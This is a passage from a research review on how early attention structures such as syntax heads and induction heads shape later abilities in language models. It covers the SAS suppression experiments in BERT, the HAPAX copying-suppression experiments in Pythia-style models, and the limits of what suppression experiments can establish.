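*L*_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens, and the sum covers every pair of words with a grammatical link. The score γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in any head, plus the largest from *j* to *i* in any head. If the largest weight from "ugly" to "nests" is 0.6 and the largest from "nests" to "ugly" is 0.3, the pair has a score of 0.9. A positive λ suppresses SAS and a negative one promotes it. The suppression runs used λ = 0.001. The links came from an automatic parser, so some were wrong.

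Because γ uses only the largest weights, the penalty is no larger when a hundred heads each give 0.1 of their attention to a linked word than when one head does. It therefore discourages strong attention by a single head much more than weak attention spread over many heads. A suppressed network could still gather some grammatical information through this weak attention.

### Structure first, grammar after

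In ordinary training, the loss on hidden tokens dropped steeply over a period of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. UAS shot up at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began its own sharp rise only after that, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the step *t* at which a measure *f* sped up the most:

break = the *t* that maximizes [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

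For example, if accuracy rose by one percentage point in the 5,000 steps before *t* and by six in the 5,000 steps after, the value at *t* would be five. The order was the same in all three runs. The jumps also remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the average attention on the correct word.

Finished models give a different impression. Across 25 published BERT models with different random starts, UAS was not correlated with BLiMP accuracy. But these models all have some SAS, so comparing them can't show what happens without it. Grammar may need SAS only up to a certain level. That would also fit the runs in which Chen and colleagues promoted SAS, where BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply after UAS started to jump but before UAS levelled off.

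Attention and grammar also change together in left-to-right models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) followed five types of BLiMP pair through the first 2,000 steps of training in small models. They compared pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose phrase had not. The models generally reached 80% accuracy sooner on the familiar phrases, with a lead of 100 to 900 steps in the main 60-million-weight model. Around the time they caught up on the unfamiliar phrases, a few heads began to attend much more to the word that determines the right form. These heads differed between rules.

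These observations show that a model can get some BLiMP pairs right because the phrase appeared in its training data, before it can apply the rule to new phrases. A network without syntax heads might therefore score well above 50%. The observations don't show that the heads caused the improvement.

### Four ways of training the same network

The table gives results for the four main conditions. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers trained each network briefly on a task before testing it. BLiMP standard errors are one to three percentage points at 100,000 steps and up to five at 300,000.

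| Condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| SAS suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

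With SAS suppressed throughout, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed its usual jump. The networks were also worse at predicting hidden tokens, but their grammar was poorer than a general slowdown in learning would explain. After 300,000 steps, they had almost the same loss as ordinary networks had after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77), but their BLiMP accuracy was 62% rather than 74%. With only three runs per condition, the size of this gap is uncertain.

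Chen and colleagues overstate their result slightly when they write in their abstract that SAS is "necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities". The suppressed networks still did better than guessing, and the researchers acknowledge later in the paper that such a network eventually represents some of these capabilities in other ways. In terms of the two tests for an early structure, grammatical ability formed, but weakly.

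Promoting SAS lowered the loss early in training but raised it substantially later in training, and it did not improve grammar at 100,000 steps. The regularizer itself may cause some of this damage, because it rewards attention to linked words even when the network could predict a hidden token better by attending to other words.

The networks that had SAS suppressed for only 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps than the ordinary ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison favours the 3,000-step networks because Chen and colleagues tried many durations and picked the one with the lowest loss at that point. These networks did not score significantly better on GLUE or BLiMP. By 300,000 steps, the losses were equal, and Chen and colleagues conclude that any difference in quality was no longer significant. They stopped the analysis there because longer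 runs often became unstable.

Brief suppression had a lasting effect on predictions. By the end of training, the predictions of a briefly suppressed network and an ordinary one differed more, on average, than those of two ordinary networks with different random starts. But the internal activity of the suppressed network and the ordinary one had become about as similar as that of two ordinary networks.

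### What the network learns instead

The first evidence for competition is the early loss of networks trained with SAS suppressed throughout. It began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, well before the steep drop in ordinary training, and for a while these networks did better than both ordinary networks and those with SAS promoted. Chen and colleagues infer that the network has another useful strategy, which it learns sooner and better without SAS.

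The researchers think the alternative strategy uses the general content of a long passage instead of local grammar. To test this, they cut passages of various lengths from ordinary text, hid one token in each, and measured the probability the network gave to the right token. The suppressed networks began to improve on the longest passages at around step 6,000, and on shorter ones later. In ordinary training, networks seemed to improve on all lengths together, although the saved checkpoints may have been too far apart to reveal an order. The suppressed networks also gave less of their attention to the nearest words.

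The suppressed networks' overall loss declined smoothly through this series of improvements. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden improvements are common throughout training but are hidden when researchers average the loss over all the data. They developed a way to find groups of examples whose losses change together, which could help identify an alternative strategy like BERT's without guessing in advance what it does.

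SAS appears in ordinary training well after step 10,000, so at step 6,000 the ordinary networks had no established syntax heads to compete with other mechanisms. At this stage the penalty must have removed something that develops earlier, perhaps a general tendency to attend to nearby words. Many grammatically linked words are neighbours, such as "ugly" and "nests", so penalizing attention between linked words also discourages attention to neighbours in general.

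Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect something closely associated with SAS instead of SAS itself. A useful control would penalize attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked. If the loss also dropped early under this control, the competitor would be attention to nearby words, and SAS would contribute little to the competition.

### When the suppression ends

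If the alternative strategy and SAS compete, the length of the suppression should matter. Chen and colleagues trained several networks with the penalty on from the start and switched it off at a different step in each. They compared the networks at step 100,000 and again at 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so that each had the same time to recover. The pattern was much the same in both comparisons.

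- **Brief suppression** made SAS appear sooner and jump higher once the penalty was off. The best results came from ending it at step 3,000.
- **Ending it at around step 6,000**, while the alternative strategy was taking hold, gave the worst networks on every overall measure. Among the BLiMP categories, only ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply) was an exception.
- **Longer suppression** delayed and weakened the jump in UAS until there was no clear jump at all. These networks did worse than ordinary ones, but not as badly as those released at around step 6,000.

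BLiMP accuracy consistently began rising sharply after SAS did, even when the penalty had changed the timing of SAS. This is better evidence that BLiMP accuracy depends on SAS than the order seen in ordinary training alone.

The results for brief and long suppression resemble those for the two strategies in *Strategy Coopetition*, where context-constrained in-weights learning helped in-context learning when half-formed but blocked it when fully formed. Chen and colleagues suggest that, during brief suppression, BERT learns associations between words that later give the syntax heads better features. If so, this alternative strategy would help SAS in its early stages and block it later. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by transferring layers from a briefly suppressed network to a new one.

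The reason for the later exclusion isn't clear either. In the two-strategy transformers, a complete strategy left almost no loss for a competitor to reduce. But BERT with the alternative strategy still had a higher loss than ordinary BERT, so learning SAS could still have reduced its loss considerably. Small changes to the weights may no longer have led towards SAS, as in the deep linear networks where one pathway learned a feature first and the other never caught up.

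Chen and colleagues conclude from the poor results at step 6,000 that a network is especially fragile during a sudden transition. The learning rate was also changing then, rising from zero over the first 10,000 steps. The changing learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because step 3,000, the best time to end the penalty, was in the same period. Repeating the experiment with a shorter rise would show how much the learning rate contributes.

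### A prerequisite that does not fade

SAS is a poor example of a scaffold because it persists. In ordinary training, UAS reached a plateau and stayed near it, apart from some instability that varied between runs. The experiments support the claim that grammatical ability depends on SAS, but they do not show syntax heads fading after the network has learned grammar.

They also leave open whether the trained network still needs SAS. Constant suppression keeps SAS from forming, so the network also lacks it during the BLiMP test. Its poor score could mean that the network needs SAS to learn grammar, to use it, or both. Switching the penalty on only after BLiMP accuracy had risen would help distinguish these possibilities. Earlier researchers found that removing syntax heads from trained networks did more harm than removing other heads. This suggests that trained networks still rely on syntax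 heads, though Chen and colleagues' objection about entangled parts could apply here.

UAS might also stay steady while individual heads change. It is computed from the best head for each type of link at each checkpoint, so the score would stay the same if one head lost its role and another took it over, as happened in the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues traced in Pythia. Individual syntax heads in BERT could therefore be temporary even though syntactic attention as a whole is not. Tracking each head separately would show whether they are.

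### Suppressing syntax and induction heads in left-to-right models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same kind of penalty to left-to-right models and looked for a different cost of specialized heads. People tend to read a word more slowly if it is hard to predict from what came before. Researchers measure this difficulty as the word's surprisal, −log *p*(word | earlier words), using the probabilities from a language model. They then fit two statistical models to human reading times, one with surprisal and one with only simpler features such as word length and frequency:

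ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

A higher ΔLL means that the language model's surprisals better predict how people read. As training continues, ΔLL rises, peaks and then often falls, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

An earlier study had placed this peak at about two billion tokens of training. Aoyama and Wilcox found that its timing varies by model: it came at about 64 million tokens in their small GPT-2 models and about two billion in Pythia. In both, it roughly coincided with the emergence of syntax heads and induction heads. The two coincided for three of their four collections of reading times but not for MECO, which has known errors.

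They first tested whether specialized heads were directly making the models less humanlike. They switched off one head at a time, at five checkpoints in each of five models, and measured how ΔLL changed. If so, removing specialized heads should have raised ΔLL more than removing other heads. Some of the 200 correlations looked strong, but their direction tended to differ between GPT-2 and Pythia, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

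They then suppressed the heads during training in GPT-2 models with two layers of eight heads. For syntax heads they used Chen and colleagues' approach, with λ set to 0.001 or 0.01. For induction heads they created sequences of 50 to 512 random tokens, repeated them, and penalized attention from each token to the one that had followed its earlier copy. (Later work on much larger models discourages copying by leaving selected tokens out of the loss.)

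UAS fell almost to zero by the end of training with the weaker syntax penalty and hardly rose with the stronger one. Stronger syntax penalties led to lower BLiMP accuracy. This extends Chen and colleagues' main result to another kind of language model, but BLiMP accuracy began to rise before syntax heads appeared, so some of that accuracy doesn't depend on them. The copying penalty kept induction scores near zero and made the models benefit less from earlier text.

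At the end of training, after ten billion tokens, the models with suppressed syntax heads generally predicted reading times better than the ordinary model. On Natural Stories, which records people reading one word at a time at their own pace, ΔLL stopped falling with the weaker penalty and kept rising with the stronger one. On Dundee, which records eye movements, the suppressed models did worse than the ordinary model around its peak, but then declined less and finished ahead. Suppressing induction heads had mixed results. It lowered the final ΔLL on MECO at both penalty strengths, and on Natural Stories at the weaker one.

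Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that forming specialized heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning causes the decline. That would explain why suppressing heads during training helped but removing single heads did not. They also suggest that the ability to use distant context, which induction heads support, may be the underlying cause. Their results give this limited support, since suppressing syntax heads helped more than suppressing induction heads, and models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, also went through a peak and a decline.

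In this case the structure competes with a property of the model's predictions, not with another known mechanism. A simpler explanation is that anything that holds back learning late in training might raise ΔLL, since ΔLL falls at that stage as models become better than people at predicting text. Comparing suppressed and ordinary models with the same loss would test this, as with the BLiMP scores of suppressed and ordinary BERT.

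### Restricting attention and then relaxing it

*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) later tested a wider range of limits on attention. It trained models with two or four layers on three sets of text and compared their surprisals with six collections of reading times. None of the limits significantly improved the fit to reading times over an unrestricted model, and their ranking varied with model size and training text. The study did not suppress syntax heads, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it is a reason to repeat that experiment in more than one small architecture.

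Some of their models had a strict limit at first and a looser one later, much like BERT with brief suppression. One type of limit, a forgetting gate, gives each token *k* a learned value *f*_*k* between 0 and 1 and changes the attention score between positions *i* and *j* to

score(*i*, *j*) = match(*i*, *j*) + Σ log *f*_*k*, summed over *k* from *j* + 1 to *i*

where match(*i*, *j*) is the usual comparison of query and key. Every logarithm is negative, so each token in between lowers the score, and some lower it more than others. When the researchers gradually relaxed this limit, BLiMP accuracy was higher from the fourth of ten epochs onwards than the final accuracy of any model whose attention mechanism stayed fixed. The fit to reading times did not improve in the same way. Gradually relaxing a penalty based only on distance gave no gain in grammar over keeping it fixed, although an earlier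 study had found one.

The forgetting gate tends to keep attention on nearby words early in training, whereas Chen and colleagues' penalty pushes attention away from them. If both can help, the benefit of brief suppression may not come from removing syntactic attention in particular. But the two studies used different models, training texts and measures of success, so a proper comparison would require testing both restrictions on the same network.

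## Suppressing copying in billion-parameter models: are induction heads a stepping stone?

In Pythia models, many function vector (FV) heads start out as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the FV mechanism. If they are right, FV heads should form late, weakly or not at all in a model that hardly learns to copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained such a model, with one billion parameters, in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), later revised as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026).

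### Removing the reward for copying

The researchers first tried to suppress induction heads directly, in three ways that all failed:

- **Penalizing induction-style attention on random repeated sequences.** The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but went on copying ordinary text.
- **Penalizing it on the training text itself.** Induction scores fell, but the model still copied. Its heads attended to a position next to the penalized one and retrieved the right token from there.
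- **Resetting any head whose induction score passed 0.3.** A model with 160 million weights ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

As long as copying still lowers the loss, training tends to produce another way to copy. The first failure also raises a doubt about Aoyama and Wilcox's copying penalty, because it too used random sequences. However, their models did benefit less from earlier text.

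Şahin and colleagues therefore changed what the model is rewarded for. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It drops a token from the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together, in the same order, earlier in the input. If each word is one token, the rule treats "the old man saw the old man sleep" like this:

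| Token | the | old | man | saw | the | old | man | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair it completes | none | the old | old man | man saw | saw the | the old | old man | man sleep |
| Counts towards the loss | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The model still reads the dropped tokens, but it gets no credit for predicting them. The loss is the average over the set *U* of tokens that remain:

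*L* = −(1/|*U*|) · Σ log *p*(token *t* | earlier tokens), summed over *t* in *U*

This rule penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. At the second "man", an induction head would predict "saw", because "saw" followed "man" before. The next token is "sleep", which counts, so the head raises the loss. Throughout the text, whenever the current token has appeared before and the next one counts, the next token is one that has never followed it. Copying is therefore always wrong on the tokens that count.

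Apart from the loss, the HAPAX model and the ordinary one had the same design, starting seed and training text. Both used Pythia's settings and trained for 19,900 steps on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Each model trained on 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX excluded 13.2 billion of them (31.7%) from its loss.

### How far copying fell

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and asked it to predict the 25th. At step 5,000, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%.

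HAPAX also trains on fewer tokens, which might slow the learning of any skill. To test this, the researchers trained a control model with 31.7% of tokens dropped at random. It reached 93.5% at step 5,000, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the drop in copying. The control's loss on held-out text was 2.70, close to the normal model's 2.67, while HAPAX's was 3.76.

Copying seems to have recovered a little as training continued. The HAPAX model had about a seventh of the ordinary model's accuracy at step 5,000 and about a third by the end.

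The effect also appeared in few-shot tasks where the answer is in the input. For example, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1% when the task was to pick the first of three listed words. HAPAX had a statistically significant advantage on only one of the 28 tasks of this kind.

Induction heads were rarer and weaker in the HAPAX model than in the ordinary model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads exceeded an induction score of 80% at some point, and they reached that level suddenly. Only one HAPAX head did, after a gradual rise over 1,800 steps. HAPAX heads that attended to the right token also often failed to copy it. Of the ten with the strongest induction-style attention, six made the right token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

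### Tasks whose answer is not in the input

The stepping-stone conjecture is about tasks that copying can't solve, which Şahin and colleagues call abstractive. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" has to produce "Cairo". They tested 34 such tasks with five worked examples each.

In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, such as one that asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers. The researchers therefore ran every task twice, once with randomly chosen examples and once with examples that excluded the right answer.

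| Tasks | Ordinary, standard test | HAPAX, standard test | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions about a passage (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
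| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall, HAPAX scores about one percentage point lower in the standard test and seven points higher when the answer is kept out. Among tasks with a statistically significant difference, it does better on 13 of 22 in the standard test and 26 of 28 when the answer is kept out.

The two averages are biased in opposite directions. The standard test favours a model that repeats answers it has seen. On the instrument task, the ordinary model scores 23.9% in the standard test and 0.0% when the right answer is kept out of the examples. Keeping the answer out favours a model that avoids repetition, which is what HAPAX trains for. If a task has only two possible answers and the examples show only the wrong one, a model can succeed just by avoiding the answer it has seen.

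The sentiment task, which asks whether a passage is positive or negative, shows both biases. The ordinary model scores 64.6% in the standard test and 2.7% with the answer kept out, while HAPAX rises from 17.4% to 36.8%. In a larger pair of models, HAPAX rises from 28.8% to 86.7%. Both HAPAX models do much worse than guessing in the standard test, which would not happen if they had worked out the task.

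The fairest comparison comes from tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation, where the right answer is almost never among the examples and the two tests agree. HAPAX does better on the word tasks; for instance, it forms the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. It also does better on translation, but those scores are too low to be strong evidence. The ordinary model does better on some other tasks. In both tests, it scores 78.2% on putting a whole word into capitals, against 59.0% for HAPAX.

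HAPAX may do better on these tasks because copying competes with other abilities, but a simpler explanation is that it averages the loss over fewer tokens. With 31.7% of tokens excluded, each remaining token counts nearly one and a half times as much, so HAPAX trains more heavily on tokens that copying can't predict. The random-masking control keeps the usual mixture of tokens and could help test this explanation, but the researchers stopped training it at step 5,000.

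The two models also acquired these abilities at about the same time. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy when the context didn't contain the answer stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both models. The ordinary model's sudden improvement from more context, measured by the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, had already peaked by step 1,600. HAPAX never showed this improvement, and its predictions eventually became worse at the 500th token than at the 50th. On tokens that copying couldn't predict, the two models improved gradually and about equally, so the sudden improvement came mostly from copying.

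### Function vector heads without strong copying

Task accuracy alone doesn't show that FV heads formed, since a model might do these tasks without them. Şahin and colleagues therefore looked for FV heads using the same kind of score as Yin and Steinhardt. The HAPAX model had them, and removing them harmed abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the strongest induction-style attention. The model also had concept heads, which copy whole words or their meanings rather than single tokens and help with tasks such as translation.

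Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's abstractive accuracy close to zero. It did less damage to the HAPAX model, and even less to a model trained with a stricter version of the rule. So the ordinary model had come to depend on a part of the induction circuit that a network can learn to do without. Similarly, the two-layer networks in *Strategy Coopetition* depended on three particular heads that others could have replaced.

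In Pythia, FV heads appear only at around step 16,000 and keep strengthening until the end of training. This run lasted only 19,900 steps, so it can show that FV heads appear without strong copying, but not that they would become as strong as usual.

HAPAX also suppressed copying more thoroughly than it suppressed the attention pattern behind it. This matters because the induction score that Yin and Steinhardt tracked measures attention, not copying. One HAPAX head scored above 80% on it, and others had weaker versions of the pattern. A future FV head might need practice at finding the token that followed an earlier match but not at copying it.

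The pattern may have survived because part of it requires almost no training of the later heads. The researchers took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which carried information about the previous token, and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although the later heads were untrained. The heads that responded most were among the five with the highest scores at the end of training. Previous-token information is also useful for other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split, so a model will probably learn it even with no reward for copying. Once that information is available, some later heads are already biased towards induction-style attention.

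Şahin and colleagues could check whether this remnant matters without any new training, because they saved both models every 100 steps. They could check whether each FV head in the HAPAX model had a raised induction score before it became an FV head. If FV heads formed from heads that never had a raised score, the evidence against the stepping-stone conjecture would be much stronger.

### A stricter rule and a larger model

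HAPAX matches tokens exactly, but "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens with very similar vectors. Training could still reward some copying between them. A stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, also drops a token from the loss if it and the token before it are similar to an earlier pair. Two tokens count as similar if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.3, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and left the model with about a tenth of the ordinary model's copying accuracy.

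The stricter model's results were mixed. Its average accuracy on the abstractive tasks was 10.9% in the standard test, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. With the answer kept out, it averaged 12.8% against 15.1%, but did better on 16 of the 26 tasks with a significant difference. It named capital cities almost as well as the ordinary model (29.1% and 29.6%) and was the best of the three at translation, with 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that translation held up because words in different languages rarely have similar vectors, so the rule seldom drops them.

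The general decline could come from properly suppressing copying, as a supporter of the stepping-stone conjecture could argue, or simply from training on fewer tokens. The stricter rule removes 52.5% of tokens from the training signal, including many that have nothing to do with copying, and the experiment had no control that dropped the same share at random.

Two larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, supported the main result more strongly. After 24,900 steps, HAPAX averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks in the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. With the answer kept out, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%. HAPAX scored higher on word forms and meanings (41.8% against 36.1%) and on translation (13.3% against 9.6%), and it now did better at capitalizing whole words too.

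The comparison includes four pairs of runs, counting the two extra pairs at one billion parameters. The extra pairs were trained on different hardware with a different number format, and stopped at 18,000 steps. They showed the same pattern, with eight and nine induction heads above 80% in the ordinary models and one and two in the HAPAX models. Four pairs make it unlikely that the broad result is a fluke, but they are too few to settle small differences on individual tasks.

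### Encouraging copying instead

If induction heads were a bottleneck for in-context learning (ICL), giving a model more practice at copying should help. Sabry and Belz (2025) tried this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct, which inserts snippets into the training data. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. In other runs, the second half of the snippet was reversed, or a coin flip decided its direction. They trained models of three sizes with three seeds each, using the same amount of computation for every model of a given size.

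On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made little difference. On 19 simple few-shot tasks, the largest models did clearly worse with them:

| Model size | Natural text only | Copied snippets | Reversed snippets | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion weights | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

The paper's abstract describes Bi-Induct as reliably increasing the activity of induction heads, but the detailed results support this only for the two smaller model sizes. At one billion weights, the model trained on natural text alone had the strongest induction heads in the early layers, and 12 of its examined heads had a positive induction score, compared with six in the model trained on copied snippets. Accuracy suffered most at this size, even though the snippets had not clearly increased induction.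 The snippets also displaced natural text, and all three models trained with them were worse at predicting it. Accuracy fell even on picking the first of three words, a task that copying can solve, from 69.4% to 52.4%.

Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the one-billion-parameter models, few-shot accuracy fell by 19.5% of its original value for the model trained on natural text and by 8.7% to 14.5% for the others. They conclude that a mechanism can be easy to detect without the model relying on it. But unlike Yin and Steinhardt, they did not spare induction heads that also act as FV heads, so removing those may have caused some of the loss. They also didn't measure FV heads, so Bi-Induct tests whether extra training on copying improves ICL, not whether FV heads need induction. Even if they do, ordinary text might already provide enough copying examples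 that adding more doesn't help.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, put a ready-made induction circuit into an untrained model with 127 million weights. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then copied its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a model with otherwise random weights. They trained that model on new text with a new vocabulary. After 30 million words, the transplanted parts gave 79% of the improvement that came from starting with the whole donor, compared with 37% for the same first layer with six random heads. A circuit they built by hand, without copying any of the donor's weights, did as well as the whole donor.

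An induction circuit clearly helped early in training, but the benefit faded. While only the models that began with the English donor had induction heads, they were about 30% ahead in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The gap began to close once ordinary models formed their own induction heads, between 15 and 30 million words, and was down to about 4% at 100 million. We would expect this if the circuit helps only by copying. If it also sped up the formation of later mechanisms, the early start might have had a more lasting effect. However, the experiment would probably have missed any effect on FV heads, because Fittschen and colleagues measured perplexity rather than few-shot accuracy, and 100 million words is less than a hundredth of the text that Pythia is trained on before FV heads appear.

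Some evidence points the other way. Kapl and colleagues found that both their grown model and a model that runs one block of its layers twice relied more than usual on induction heads for few-shot tasks. Both also did better than an ordinary model at few-shot mathematics problems. But these designs change much besides induction, and FV heads remained important in both.

### Are induction heads needed?

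FV heads can form without strong copying, so by the formation test strong copying is not a scaffold for them, at least at this scale and in the first 20,000 steps. HAPAX sharply reduced copying throughout the period when these heads normally emerge, but they still emerged, with no visible delay in the tasks that depend on them. In BERT, by contrast, suppressing the syntax heads left grammatical performance well below normal.

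In 2025, Şahin and colleagues concluded that copying is "not essential" for learning abstractive ICL. The 2026 revision claims somewhat less, describing the developmental link between the two as weaker than researchers had thought. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because the attention pattern remained in a weak form and the stricter variant performed worse on most kinds of task.

A modest version of the conjecture also remains possible. In ordinary training, induction heads form long before FV heads, and a head that already finds relevant earlier tokens may be the easiest one to turn into an FV head. HAPAX can't rule this out, because it shows what a model does when copying is mostly suppressed. A more direct test would let a model learn to copy normally, switch to the HAPAX loss at around step 5,000, and see whether the heads that would otherwise have become FV heads still do.

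## What a suppression result can and cannot establish

Suppressing syntax heads left BERT with poor grammar, while suppressing copying did not stop function vector (FV) heads from forming. A suppression experiment only shows how the later mechanism developed in a run where researchers interfered with training, and most outcomes are consistent with more than one role for the early structure. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that grammar needs syntax heads or that FV heads do not need induction heads.

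### Five outcomes

| When researchers suppress the early structure, the later mechanism… | Possible explanations | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| does not form | It needs the structure; the run was too short; the intervention damaged training in general | A longer run, a matched control, supplying the missing part |
| forms late or weakly | The structure speeds up learning; the network lost capacity or training signal | A matched control, varying the strength and timing |
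| forms as usual | The structure is a bystander; its help and hindrance cancel out; too much of it survived | Stronger suppression, suppressing its parts separately |
| forms early | The structure is a competitor; the intervention made the task easier | Blocking the structure without changing the data |
| forms by another route | The network needs the structure's function but not those particular parts; it needs neither | Finding the substitute and suppressing that too |

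Every training run ends, so "does not form" means only "did not form in the time available". For example, if Singh and colleagues had stopped training during the long plateau in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, their network would have seemed unable to learn its task.

A delay is weak evidence that a particular structure matters. The same network had eight heads in layer 2, and several became strong induction heads. Singh and colleagues retrained it with only one of the eight switched on, testing each head in turn. The network learned the task almost perfectly every time, but later than it did with all eight, so the extra heads sped up learning even though they were not necessary.

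If the later mechanism forms as usual, what the result can establish depends on how thoroughly the early structure was suppressed. HAPAX left a weak form of the induction attention pattern in place, so it can't show whether FV heads need that pattern. The number of runs also matters, because two or three per condition can reveal a large effect but easily miss a small one.

If suppressing the early structure makes the later mechanism form sooner, that suggests the two compete, especially if the effect grows with the amount of suppression. But simple early solutions don't always slow later learning. Edelman and colleagues found that counting single tokens seemed to delay the bigram strategy, and they contrast this with theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues (2023), in which partial solutions speed up learning.

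If an early structure is suppressed and the later mechanism forms by another route, its performance may look normal, so researchers have to examine the circuit inside the suppressed network. In *Strategy Coopetition*, for example, in-context learning (ICL) needed previous-token attention but not the three heads that normally supplied it.

### Ruling out general damage

Using a penalty or a change to the loss to suppress an early structure also affects other parts of training. It may remove training signal that the later mechanism would have used, or disturb the weights at a sensitive time. A matched control applies the same amount of interference without targeting the structure. The relevant comparison is then between the suppressed run and the control, rather than between the suppressed run and an ordinary run.

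HAPAX had such a control, but only for the first 5,000 steps. Ranadive and colleagues' experiment on class-selective neurons in image classifiers had none, and some of its results suggest general damage. Raising selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy. Whether they raised or lowered selectivity, the network predicted a few classes too often during those epochs.

The suppression experiment was also repeated in two smaller networks, where selectivity rose early only in the last two of the four groups of layers. Starting the penalty at the beginning of training still did more harm than starting it at epoch 5. If the penalty covered the same first three groups, two of them had no early rise to suppress. A penalty that changed the early weights as much, without targeting selectivity, would show how much of the harm came from suppressing selectivity.

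Controls can also change how we interpret an ablation. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced Pythia-160M's internal vector at the repeated name early in training, a random vector of the same length helped almost as much as one from a prompt without the repetition (0.920 against 0.953). Nearly all the benefit therefore came from removing the original vector.

### Varying the strength and timing

If a later mechanism depends on an early structure, removing more of the structure should usually do more harm. Ranadive and colleagues also tried two penalties between their weakest and strongest, and starting the penalty early generally did more harm when the penalty was stronger.

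This gradient is useful evidence, but general damage also grows with the strength of a penalty. Plotting performance against how much of the structure remains, with a matched control at each penalty strength, gives a better comparison. Performance may not change smoothly as the structure is reduced, because the later mechanism may need only a certain amount of it.

Ideally, researchers could also promote the structure as well as suppress it. Wang and Murfet (2026), whose work Şahin and colleagues describe, can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with three million weights by changing how much individual training tokens count. The same approach could show whether a later mechanism forms earlier or later when the induction heads do.

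Changing when the suppression starts shows when the network needs the structure. For the image classifiers, only a penalty from the first epoch did much harm, because most of the rise in selectivity happened before the second epoch. More frequent checkpoints showed that selectivity rose within the first 2,000 of about 10,000 batches in the first epoch and began to settle after a few thousand.

Changing when the suppression stops shows whether the harm is permanent. Ranadive and colleagues found that the classifiers recovered if the penalty ended after four epochs, but never caught up if it stayed on for 60.

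Timing experiments have their own confound, because networks are often more sensitive to any disturbance early in training. The learning rate may also be changing, as it was in the BERT experiments. The matched control therefore needs to start and stop at the same times as the suppression.

### Supplying the missing part

Suppose that suppressing structure X prevents mechanism Y, and researchers think this is because X normally builds a part that Y needs. They can test this by supplying the part while X remains blocked:

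1. Train a donor network until it has the part.
2. Copy the part into a new network and freeze it.
3. Train the rest of the new network with X still suppressed.
4. Compare it with a network that received an unrelated or untrained part.

If Y forms only with the right part, the absence of that part explains the failure better than general damage does. The donor should not have already learned Y, because its weights might then contain some of the finished mechanism, so Singh and colleagues used a second donor for which ICL had never been useful.

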